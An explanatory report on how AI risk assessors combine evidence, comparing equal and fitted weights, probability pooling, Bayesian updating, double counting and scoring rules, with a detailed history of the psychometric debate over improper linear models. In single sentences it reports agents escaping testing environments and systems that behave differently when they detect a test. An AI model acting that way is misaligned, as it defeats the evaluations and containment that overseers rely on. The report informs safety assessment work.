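# Combining evidence in AI risk assessment: simple rules and precise probabilistic methods

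## Three ways of combining evidence about AI risk

An AI risk assessment estimates how likely an AI system is to cause or worsen harm, and how severe that harm would be. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and the safety commitments AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul all call for such assessments of the most advanced systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that all three largely leave the choice of method open.

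AI risk assessors have to form one judgment from different kinds of evidence: scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), probabilities from experts, incident reports, and written scenarios of an attack or accident. They can use simple methods, such as equal weights, plain averages and broad categories, or more elaborate ones, such as estimating weights from data, building networks of conditional probabilities and running simulations. Which works better depends largely on the kind of combining they are doing.

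### The three tasks

One task is adding up indicators, which are measured quantities that help predict an outcome. For example, an assessor might add up an AI system's scores on ten hacking benchmarks to predict whether it could break into a real company's network. The simple rule is to weight the indicators equally. The assessor puts them all on the same scale, makes sure that a higher value always means the outcome is more likely, and adds them up. The precise method uses fitted weights, which an analyst estimates from past cases so that the weighted sum predicts those cases as well as possible. The research organisation Epoch AI does something similar in its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general capability that gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. However, Epoch AI fits the index to the benchmark scores themselves, not to any record of harm.

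Pooling combines several probabilities for the same event, such as five forecasters' estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will do a billion dollars of damage by 2030. The simple rule is to take the mean or the median. The precise method weights each forecaster or model by its track record. Weather forecasters use a version of this called Bayesian model averaging. According to Jackson and colleagues, it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower prediction intervals than the raw collection of models.

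One way to estimate the risk of a harmful scenario is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a formula with three factors: the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. For an AI system that might help design a pathogen, the simple rule is to multiply one best guess for each step. The precise method is to use a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables and their dependencies with conditional probabilities attached, or a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain quantities at random thousands of times and records the spread of results.

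The three tasks are easy to confuse, but they require very different arithmetic. Suppose the figure "20%" appears three times. If three forecasters gave it for the same event, their average is 20%. If it is the chance of each of three successive steps, the chance that all three happen is 0.8%. If three independent findings would each, alone, have moved an assessor from 10% to 20%, together they justify about 56%.

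Many assessments mix the tasks. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) weigh the evidence for consciousness in AI systems, a different subject from risk that poses a similar problem of combining evidence. Their model uses 206 indicators to compute a probability under each of 13 views of consciousness, then averages across the views. For the language models of 2024, the average was 8% both with equal weights on the views and with weights from experts' plausibility ratings. The team warns against taking that figure at face value, since it depends heavily on the starting probability of one in six. The choice of weights made little difference when averaging across the views, but weights could still matter at the earlier stage, where the indicators feed into each view.

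### Odds and Bayes' rule

An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and odds of O convert back to a probability of O / (1 + O). Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | +1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

The odds in each row are three times the odds in the row above. The log-odds therefore increase by 1.10 from each row to the next, while the probability increases by uneven amounts.

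Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when evidence arrives. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. The rule is P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Writing the same line for "not H" and dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is often the hardest part to know:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

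The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Orloff and Bloom's MIT course notes, *Bayesian Updating* (2022), give the example of a disease that affects 0.5% of people and a test that detects 99% of cases, with a 2% false-positive rate. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the disease by about 50, but only to about 1 to 4, a probability of about 20%, because the disease is so rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows that this form is useful for disputed subjects because people who disagree about the prior can still agree on how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence.

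With two findings, the assessor updates twice. The exact formula multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the first finding, and then by the likelihood ratio of the second *given the first*. Now suppose the findings are independent given the hypothesis. That is, among cases where H is true, knowing one finding gives no information about the other, and the same holds among cases where H is false. The second ratio is then simply that finding's own ratio, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

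posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + ln(ratio 1) + ln(ratio 2)

So adding up the evidence is exactly right under this condition. If every finding also has the same likelihood ratio, equal weights give the full Bayesian answer, and the assessor only needs to count the findings.

Findings can meet this condition and still be correlated overall. Orloff and Bloom imagine picking one of five dice, with 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 sides, and rolling it twice. A 7 on the first roll makes an 11 on the second more likely, since it rules out the two smallest dice. But for any particular die the rolls are independent, so multiplying the likelihoods is correct. In the same way, two good tests for a dangerous capability will tend to agree across a mixed batch of AI systems because both respond to the capability. The condition fails when something else the tests share also affects their results.

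### Double counting

Suppose the prior odds that a certain AI system could guide a novice through a working cyberattack are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The system passes two tests, and each pass is three times as likely if the system has this ability as if it doesn't. If the tests are independent given whether the system has the ability, the odds rise from 1/9 to 3/9 to 9/9, and the probability becomes 50%. If the second test merely repeats the first, for example by using the same tasks under another name, passing the first guarantees passing the second. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 3/9 and the probability is 25%.

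Partial overlap usually gives a result in between. For example, a second ratio of 1.5 gives 33%. Shiller and colleagues borrow Wittgenstein's illustration of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that both relied on one wire report would be stronger evidence than two copies of the same paper, but weaker than reports from two reporters working separately.

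Langley and Sage (2013), in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, trace the error through a "naive" classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes by multiplying likelihoods as if all attributes were independent within each class. If an attribute appears twice, its likelihood is multiplied in twice, which doubles its influence. With three attributes, the program can perfectly learn the rule "class A if at least two are present". With a duplicate of one attribute added, it gets one of the eight possible cases wrong, however many examples it is trained on. Langley and Sage tried a crude remedy in which the program chose attributes one at a time and stopped when any further one would lower its accuracy. On six datasets, this raised accuracy in the three where the naive version had done badly and maintained it in the other three.

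How much double counting matters depends on how the estimate is used. *Bayes and Naive Bayes Classifier* (2014) notes that a classifier can have grossly inaccurate probabilities and still pick the right class, as long as that class gets the highest probability. In the cyberattack case, a policy of adding safeguards above 20% leads to the same decision whether the estimate is 25% or 50%, but a policy with a 40% threshold would add them only at the 50% estimate.

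People also make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes it as treating information from other people as independent when it has a common source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how it affects someone who combines their own judgment with an AI system's advice. It does no harm if the two draw on separate information, but if they overlap, the person mistakes agreement for independent confirmation. Similarly, when five experts have all read the same evaluation, their agreement does not amount to five independent pieces of evidence.

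### Accuracy on new cases

A rule nearly always scores better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones, because fitting picks up chance patterns in the data as well as real ones. Analysts usually correct for this with cross-validation. They split the data into, for example, five parts, fit the rule on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring once. Anything learned from the data, including the averages used to put indicators on a common scale, must come only from the four parts used for fitting.

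*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this to 96 configurations of advanced language models, each configuration being one model at one reasoning setting. All had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. For four of them, which test professional and agentic work, the paper predicted each configuration's score from its scores on the other eleven. Errors are in standard deviations.

| Basis of the prediction | Error on fitted cases | Error on held-out cases |
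|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the other scores | 0.463 | 0.474 |
| Three statistical factors | 0.410 | 0.433 |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 0.391 | 0.438 |

The last row shows the best fit but slightly worse predictions than the row above it. The plain mean accounted for 77% of the variation in the held-out scores. The three factors did better than the plain mean under linear methods, which fitted best, but worse under tree-based methods.

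Probabilities for yes-or-no events need a different measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can affect only the second term, which is zero only when p equals q, and so does best by stating an honest belief. In the repeated test example, the correct probability is 25%. A forecaster who says 25% has an expected score of 0.1875, while one who double counts the evidence and says 50% has an expected score of 0.25.

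The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It also rewards honesty, but it treats very small probabilities quite differently from the Brier score. Suppose one forecaster gave a disaster a probability of 1%, another gave it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecaster who had said 0% would score infinity. For rare catastrophes, the choice of scoring rule can therefore determine which forecaster looks better.

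### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction on new cases into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the rule's average prediction over all the datasets it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions would change from one dataset to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule could predict from those indicators. Touzet and colleagues make a closely related distinction between approximation error, which comes from a model that is too simple and remains however much data is added, and estimation error, which more data can usually reduce.

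Equal weights have some bias, because the best weights are rarely equal, but almost no variance, because there are no separate weights to learn. Fitted weights have less bias and more variance. In ordinary regression, the variance term is roughly the noise multiplied by the number of weights and divided by the number of cases. With twelve weights, it is about a fifth of the noise at 60 cases and a hundredth at 1,200. The fitted rule usually becomes more accurate than the equal one somewhere between those sample sizes, at a point that depends on how unequal the best weights are.

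The same trade-off applies to dependence, because ignoring all correlations produces bias but estimating them all from little data produces variance. Shiller and colleagues assumed that their indicators were independent, though they knew this was false, partly because correlations are hard to specify and the extra parameters would raise the risk of overfitting. Jackson and colleagues count 45 pairwise correlations among ten quantities, and 206 quantities have 21,115.

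### Why AI risk is a hard case

Analysts have few outcomes against which to check AI risk models. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models concern have not occurred, and Jackson and colleagues find near misses poorly documented. There are some precursors. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, from the OECD's AI policy observatory, mentions recent incidents in which autonomous AI agents escaped their testing environments. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) describes a finding from the second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, that there is little systematic data on how common or severe the harms are for the vast majority of AI risks. Without outcomes, an analyst cannot fit weights to harm or score forecasts of it, and has to use substitutes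 such as other benchmark scores.

Cross-validation with random parts also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, but the field changes quickly. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes members of the team behind the safety report as writing that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". Some systems can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A benchmark score may therefore mean something different for new systems than for those an analyst used to estimate its weight. Fitting on older systems and scoring on newer ones is a harsher and probably fairer check than random splitting.

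Indicators also tend to move together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks, and 0.68 even for pairs from different categories such as mathematics and coding. Zhu found that a single component explained 79.4% of the variance across twelve benchmarks, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that one capability number per model predicts most benchmark scores well. Wide ranges of release dates account for part of this correlation, because systems released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. However, across the 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), capability scores correlated weakly or negatively with safety scores.

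High correlation between benchmarks is ambiguous evidence. Ten benchmarks may agree because each independently detects a capability that leads to harm, in which case their agreement is strong evidence of risk. They may also agree because they share question formats or because their questions leaked into the same training data, in which case ten results provide little more evidence than one. Assessors could use a record of outcomes to determine which explanation is right, which they can't do from correlations alone, but hardly any such record exists for the gravest risks.

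## Why equal weights on indicators lose so little accuracy

Psychologists have doubted the value of elaborate weights for about a century. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1936 that weighting test scores was "not worth the trouble", as de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues recount in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019). The best-known evidence for that view is in Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An "improper" model uses weights, such as equal, random or guessed ones, that were not chosen to best fit the data.

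### Dawes's comparisons

The article summarises five studies that Dawes and Corrigan analysed in 1974. In each one, people predicted an outcome from a set of indicators. Dawes and Corrigan made the same predictions by adding up the indicators with several kinds of weights. For one kind, they drew 10,000 sets of random weights per study and fixed only the sign of each weight. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies.

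| Outcome | Cases | Indicators | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 90 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
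| Faculty ratings of students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The judges were 29 clinical psychologists, 80 graduate students at Illinois, 41 at Oregon, and an admissions committee whose ratings Dawes could use for only 23 of the 111 students. They did worst in every row. Even individually, only five of the 29 psychologists beat the equal-weighted sum, and none beat the fitted one. Because even random weights beat the average judge, comparing weights with judges does little to show which weights to choose.

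For that question, the relevant columns are equal weights and fitted weights on new cases. The two rows on grades concern the same 90 students, so the table contains three separate comparisons, and equal weights did better in two of them. The fifth study doesn't help answer the question, because its experimenters assigned values to ellipses using a formula that treated size, eccentricity and greyness alike. That more or less guaranteed that equal weights would match the best possible weights, and both correlated 0.97 with the assigned values.

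Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per indicator before they do better than equal weights on new cases. The rule matches the results of the psychiatric study, where fitted weights did clearly better with 78 cases per indicator, and the study of grades, where equal weights did slightly better with nine at most. It matches the faculty ratings less well. Dawes fitted those weights on half the sample, or about 18 students per indicator, so the two methods should have been roughly level, but equal weights did better by 0.10. With so few students, chance may account for a good part of that gap.

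### Why the exact weights matter so little

One analyst combines two indicators as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y, so they disagree about which indicator matters more. If X and Y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the covariance of the two sums is 2 + 2 = 4 and each sum has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the sums correlate 4/5, or 0.80. If X and Y instead correlate 0.5, the covariance rises to 6.5 and each variance to 7, so the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93.

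The equal-weighted sum X + Y lies between 2X + Y and X + 2Y. It correlates 0.95 with either of them when X and Y are uncorrelated, and 0.98 when X and Y correlate 0.5. According to *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978), the equal-weighted sum of two uncorrelated indicators still correlates 0.89 with the correct sum when one true weight is three times the other. At five to one, the correlation is 0.83.

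These correlations determine how much predictive accuracy equal weights lose. If the best possible sum correlates R with the outcome, and another sum correlates c with the best one, then the other sum's correlation with the outcome is R × c. It explains a fraction c² of the variance that the best sum explains. When the true weights are 2 and 1 and the indicators are uncorrelated, equal weights keep 90% of the explained variance. A correlation of 0.50 with the outcome would fall to 0.47, a difference that few studies of ordinary size could detect.

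Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" to describe how accuracy is highest at the best weights but falls slowly as the weights move away from them. This also explains why random weights do well, since a set with the right signs is usually in the range where accuracy is still high. Equal weights must beat the average random set, because the average of thousands of random sets is itself an equal-weighted sum, and averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each set.

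The statistician S. S. Wilks had proved a more general result in 1938. If there are enough indicators and they correlate positively, almost any two weighted sums of them give nearly the same predictions. This happens because each indicator has a part it shares with the others and a part of its own. In a long sum, the shared parts add up while the separate parts tend to cancel, whatever the weights.

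Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out in 1975 how badly equal weights could do. For two indicators, the worst case is that one has no weight in the correct sum. The equal-weighted sum still correlates 0.71 with the correct one if the indicators are uncorrelated, and 0.87 if they correlate 0.5. Einhorn and Hogarth also pointed out that a few outliers in the sample cannot distort equal weights.

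There is a catch in this. Weights matter least when the indicators nearly duplicate one another, which is also when adding more of them helps least. A formula that Dawes gives in a footnote makes this easy to calculate. If k standardised indicators each correlate v with the outcome, and r with one another, their sum correlates

k × v / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

with the outcome. Ten indicators that each correlate 0.3 with the outcome reach 0.57 together if r is 0.2, but only 0.35 if r is 0.7. In the second case an analyst can choose almost any positive weights without harm, and could also have stopped after two or three indicators. AI benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, look more like the second case.

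### Wainer's theorem and its correction

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to quantify the loss in general. Suppose the outcome and all the indicators are standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the indicators are uncorrelated. If an indicator's true weight is β and the analyst uses a instead, the share of the outcome's variance that the weighted sum explains falls by (β − a)². For example, if the true weight is 0.9, using any weight between 0.8 and 1.0 lowers that share by at most 1 percentage point.

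If the true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75 and the analyst uses 0.5 for every indicator, the average squared error per weight is 1/48, the variance of that distribution. With k indicators, the average loss is therefore at most k/48 of the variance. Wainer gave this limit as k/96 because he integrated the squared error over the interval, getting 1/96, but did not divide by the interval's width of 0.5.

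Within about a year, Nijsse and a colleague at Groningen (1977) corrected the mistaken figure in a footnote to *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses*. They also tried equal weights on real data, predicting the type of secondary school that pupils would reach from two or three indicators at a time, such as intelligence and attainment tests. Equal weights usually lost little, though in two analyses they lost more than 3/48 of the variance, or about 6%. These losses were measured on the same pupils used for fitting, which favours the fitted weights. Nijsse and the colleague also concluded that if equal weights predict almost as well, a fitted weight is poor evidence that one indicator is more important than another.

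*Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* (Rozeboom, 1979) cites a correction that James Laughlin published in 1978. That same year, McClelland still gave the old figure of 2.1% for the expected loss with two indicators, when it should have been 4.2%.

The doubled loss is still small, but its size relative to the variance the indicators explain matters more. A true weight in Wainer's range has an average square of 1/4 + 1/48, or 13/48, so each uncorrelated indicator explains 13/48 of the variance on average. Equal weights lose 1/48 per indicator, or about 1/13 of the explained variance. Rozeboom's method gives the same answer. A correlation of 0.60 with the outcome would drop to about 0.58.

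Wainer thought the theorem would hold for any range of weights 0.5 wide, which shows why measuring the loss in absolute terms can mislead. If the true weights lie between −0.25 and 0.25, the equal weight in the middle is zero, so equal weights predict nothing. The expected loss is still k/48, which looks harmless on Wainer's measure even though it is now everything the indicators explain.

Rozeboom found a deeper problem with the theorem's assumptions. When indicators are uncorrelated, their squared weights add up to the share of variance they explain, which cannot exceed 1. Since the squares average 13/48, the assumptions can hold for at most three indicators. Ten would have to explain 271% of the variance. More indicators require smaller weights, so it is more useful to state the loss as a proportion of the variance the indicators explain. If the weights vary as much relative to their average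 as Wainer's do, equal weights lose about 1/13 of that variance.

Correlation between the indicators leaves the expected loss unchanged on Wainer's measure, although Wainer also wrote that it would reduce the loss considerably. The full expression for the loss adds, for each pair of indicators, the product of their two weight errors and their correlation. If the true weights vary independently around 0.5, one error is as likely to offset the other as to reinforce it, so these terms average to zero and the expected loss stays at k/48.

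Correlation raises the amount of variance the indicators explain. Two uncorrelated indicators with weights in Wainer's range explain 26/48 of the variance on average, and with a correlation of 0.5 they explain 38/48. The expected loss from equal weights is 2/48 in both cases, so it falls from 1/13 to 1/19 of the explained variance. Part of this loss comes from the weights being too high or too low overall, which does not change how the sum ranks cases. An analyst with some outcome data can remove that part by rescaling the sum, and the remaining loss shrinks as the correlation rises.

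Much of the practical case for equal weights still holds after these corrections, but Wainer's conclusion that "it is a very rare situation that calls for regression weights which are unequal" does not. According to de Rooij and colleagues, Robert Pruzek and Brian Frederick replied in 1978 that equal weights were beneficial only in very limited situations. Wainer took a milder view when he wrote on the subject again that year, as Laughlin (1979) acknowledges in *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression*.

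### How many cases fitted weights need

The size of the loss makes it possible to see where Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases comes from, and when it will mislead. Let R² be the share of the outcome's variance that the best weights would explain, and L the share of *that* which equal weights lose. Equal weights then cost L × R². Fitted weights cost about (1 − R²) × weights / cases, the variance term for ordinary regression. The two costs are equal when

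cases per indicator ≈ (1 − R²) / (L × R²)

If the best weights would explain 30% of the variance and equal weights lose 1/13 of that, the break-even point is about 30 cases per indicator. If the best weights would explain only 10% and equal weights lose the same fraction, the break-even point is 117. For a predictable outcome with quite unequal weights, such as an R² of 0.6 and a loss of 20%, it is between three and four. Dawes notes that the answer depends on how well the indicators predict and how they correlate, so the rule of thumb is best treated as a middle case.

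The approximation fits the table reasonably well. In the psychiatric study, the best weights explained 21% of the variance and equal weights lost 45% of that, which puts the break-even point at about eight patients per indicator, and the researchers had 78. For the faculty ratings, if the best weights would explain 25% of the variance on new students and equal weights would lose 1/13 of that, the break-even point is 39 students per indicator. Dawes had 18, so under those assumptions we would expect equal weights to win, as they did.

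The approximation also helps with a disagreement from the 1970s. Einhorn and Hogarth did not recommend equal weights where a large sample showed that the true weights differed. Wainer would have kept them even then, because they lose only a modest amount of accuracy compared with the true weights. With enough data, fitted weights will predict better than equal weights whenever the true weights are unequal, but never by more than L × R². How large L can get depends on a few conditions.

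### Knowing the direction

Equal weights require an assessor to know which way each indicator points. If three uncorrelated indicators each have a true weight of 0.4, their sum explains 48% of the variance when all the signs are right. If the assessor gets one sign wrong, that indicator cancels one of the others and the sum explains 5%. Without the doubtful indicator, the sum of the other two explains 32%. These figures support Wainer's advice to discard any indicator whose direction is unknown.

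A wrong sign does less damage in a longer list. With ten uncorrelated indicators of equal weight, one wrong sign reduces the explained variance to 64% of what it would be with every sign correct, while omitting that indicator reduces it to 90%. So an assessor who is even moderately unsure of an indicator's sign usually does better to leave that indicator out.

Experts usually supply the directions, and Dawes thought this was what they were good at. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a weighted sum of the recorded features did.

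Putting the indicators on a common scale matters too. Dawes's students had entrance test scores in the hundreds and grade averages between 3 and 4. In a raw sum, the grades would hardly count, even though both had equal nominal weight.

Irrelevant indicators also reduce accuracy, though less than ones given the wrong sign. In the comments on *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, a forum post about Dawes's article, one reader argued that irrelevant indicators would cancel one another out. Others replied, correctly, that they would degrade the signal. Each useless indicator adds its own random variation to the sum, so five useful indicators plus five useless ones, all uncorrelated, explain half as much of the variation in the outcome as the five useful ones alone.

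Dawes also recommended equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome. For example, a psychology department might want to admit students who will have fulfilling careers, but it would have to wait 20 years to find out who did, and it lacks a good definition of fulfilment. It can still add up test scores, grades and references. Someone assessing catastrophic risk from AI is in a similar position. Equal weights can be used in such cases, but without results nobody can check whether each indicator points in the assumed direction. The evidence that equal weights are accurate comes from studies that could measure the outcome.

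### Positive correlation

Rozeboom derived a formula for the share of explained variance that equal weights keep. It takes a simple form when every pair of indicators has the same correlation r:

share kept = 1 / (1 + v² × (1 − r) / (1 + (k − 1)r))

Here k is the number of indicators, and v² is the variance of the true weights divided by the square of their average, so it is larger when the weights are more unequal. For five indicators, the formula gives these results.

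| True weights | r = −0.2 | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 64% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 43% | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12% | 46% | 65% | 83% |

Equal weights lose little accuracy when indicators have a modest positive correlation, even if the best weights are quite unequal. A modest negative correlation makes equal weights much less accurate, even if the best weights are fairly similar, because the sum cancels most of what the indicators measure and the remainder may have hardly any relation to the outcome.

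This may partly explain why equal weights did badly in the psychiatric study. Each of the 11 scores measured how closely a patient's answers resembled those of people with a particular disorder. Some scores presumably had to count negatively in predicting psychosis rather than neurosis. If patients who report many symptoms tend to score high on everything, then reversing some scores makes them correlate negatively with the rest.

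McClelland argued that desirable qualities are normally negatively correlated when people choose between options. People can reject an option that is worse in every respect without a formula, and among the options that remain, one that is better in one way is generally worse in another. For example, faster ways of getting to work tend to cost more. McClelland estimated that the correlation between two desirable qualities in such a set typically lies between −0.7 and −1. If the correlation is −0.93 and one quality's true weight is three times the other's, equal weights would account for only about 12% of the variation in how good the options are.

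Dawes and McClelland both discuss a dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a new type of handgun bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate the bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and everyone accepted it. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, but also notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet. Any positive weights would have picked one of those eight. The choice of weights still mattered, because McClelland reports a correlation of −0.98 between stopping power and safety, so different weights could easily have picked a different one of the eight.

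Equal weights can lose much more accuracy than the average correlation suggests if the indicators form separate groups. Suppose an AI system takes six tests, three of hacking skill and three of biology, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and zero between the groups. The average correlation is 0.32. If the harm depends equally on the three biology tests and not at all on hacking, equal weights keep only 50% of the explained variance, because half of the sum has nothing to do with the harm. The formula above, applied to the average correlation, gives 79%. Rozeboom's more general analysis accounts for this by making the maximum loss from equal weights depend on how strong the second-largest pattern in the data is compared with the largest.

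### Similar validity

An indicator's validity is its correlation with the outcome. Equal weights work well when the validities are similar and badly when one indicator is much better than the others. The five indicators in the last row of the table above might have true weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If they are uncorrelated, the correctly weighted sum explains 53% of the variance and the equal-weighted sum explains 24%. The best indicator alone explains 49%, so an assessor who added the four weak ones with equal weight for thoroughness would lose about half of the explained variance.

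Dawes describes a similar result in a study of bankruptcy. Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74% of the firms on average. Other researchers had found that fitted weights classified about 78% of new cases correctly. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of Libby's firms correctly. Hogarth and Karelaia later derived the probabilities that a single indicator, equal weights and fitted weights will each pick the better of two options. Two of the main factors that decide which method does best are how much the indicators' validities vary and how strongly the indicators correlate.

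Experts may make this problem rarer. The forum post suggests that they tend to select indicators that are similarly important and correlated with one another, and equal weights do well under those conditions. If so, equal weights are accurate partly because experts chose the indicators. A list assembled for another reason, such as which tests were already available, would not have the same advantage.

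An assessor who suspects that one indicator dominates can give it a larger weight without estimating exact weights. Rozeboom concluded that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort" and that small whole numbers would nearly always do. In the example with one strong indicator and four weak ones, the true ratio is 7 to 1, but a weight of 4 for the strong one and 1 for each of the others keeps 97% of the explained variance.

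## Where fitted weights beat equal weights, domain by domain

By the break-even formula, fitted weights beat equal weights once an analyst has enough cases, which can mean anywhere from three per indicator to more than a hundred. Statisticians have disagreed since the 1970s about which figure is typical, partly because fields really do differ and partly because of the data each side chose to test on.

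### Contests on simulated and real data

Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, concluded that social scientists should almost never use regression coefficients to make predictions. They drew small samples from large real and synthetic datasets, estimated weights from each sample, and checked which weights best predicted the whole dataset. They compared ordinary regression, equal weights, and correlation weights, which weight each indicator by its own correlation with the outcome and ignore its overlap with the others. When regression explained less than 60% of the variance in the sample, correlation weights usually predicted better than regression, even with 100 cases per indicator. When it explained less than 40%, equal weights did best.

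*Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a post on the statistics blog Minimally Sufficient, objected to the design because it tested the weights on the whole dataset, including the sample that had produced them. This flaw should have helped regression, which fits its own sample better than any other linear rule does.

Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partially replicated Dana and Dawes's study and disagreed with its advice. Nelson restricted the parameters to a range plausible in social science and found that equal and correlation weights could perform quite differently from what Dana and Dawes had described. Nelson recommends keeping ordinary regression except in the very rare case where a researcher has strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters relate to each other.

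The break-even formula suggests why the two studies could differ so much. Suppose the best weights explain 30% of the variance and there are 100 cases per indicator. Equal weights then predict better than fitted weights only if they lose less than about 2% of the explained variance, but they lose about 8% if the true weights are in Wainer's range. With that much data, equal weights can therefore do better only if the true weights are nearly equal or the outcome is very hard to predict. Researchers set both conditions in a simulation, and Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) warn in *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* that such choices can make any method look superior. In their own pre-registered simulations, logistic regression did best in reasonably large samples, which they found unsurprising because an equivalent process had generated the data.

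Older simulations differed on the sample size at which fitted weights start to beat equal weights, according to *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (Ayres, 2020). Claudy found in 1972 that with 20 cases, equal weights did best in 16 of 18 artificial populations. Schmidt found that fitted weights were not superior until samples reached 200, and Dorans and Drasgow found that they needed about 120 cases to match equal weights.

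In Ayres's own simulations, with samples of 150 and 200, fitted weights did better relative to equal weights as the indicators' validities became more varied and as the indicators became more correlated. The second result seems to contradict Rozeboom's formula, probably because Ayres set the validities, while the formula takes the true weights as given. For example, if two indicators have validities of 0.5 and 0.3 and are uncorrelated, the best weights are also 0.5 and 0.3, and equal weights keep 94% of the explained variance. If they correlate 0.6 and the validities stay the same, the best weights become 0.5 and 0, because the weaker indicator no longer adds anything, and equal weights keep only 80%. If the best weights had stayed at 0.5 and 0.3 with that correlation, equal weights would have kept 98%. An assessor who knows only that two benchmarks correlate strongly therefore can't tell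 whether equal weights are safe.

Real data avoid the problem of invented parameters. *Simple Regression Models* (Jan Malte Lichtenberg and Özgür Şimşek, 2017) compared simple rules with state-of-the-art regression on 60 real datasets. Simple rules such as equal weights routinely predicted better, especially with small training sets. No simple rule did well on every dataset, but nearly every dataset had at least one simple rule that did well. This supports equal weights less than it may seem to, because an analyst has to pick the rule before seeing which one works.

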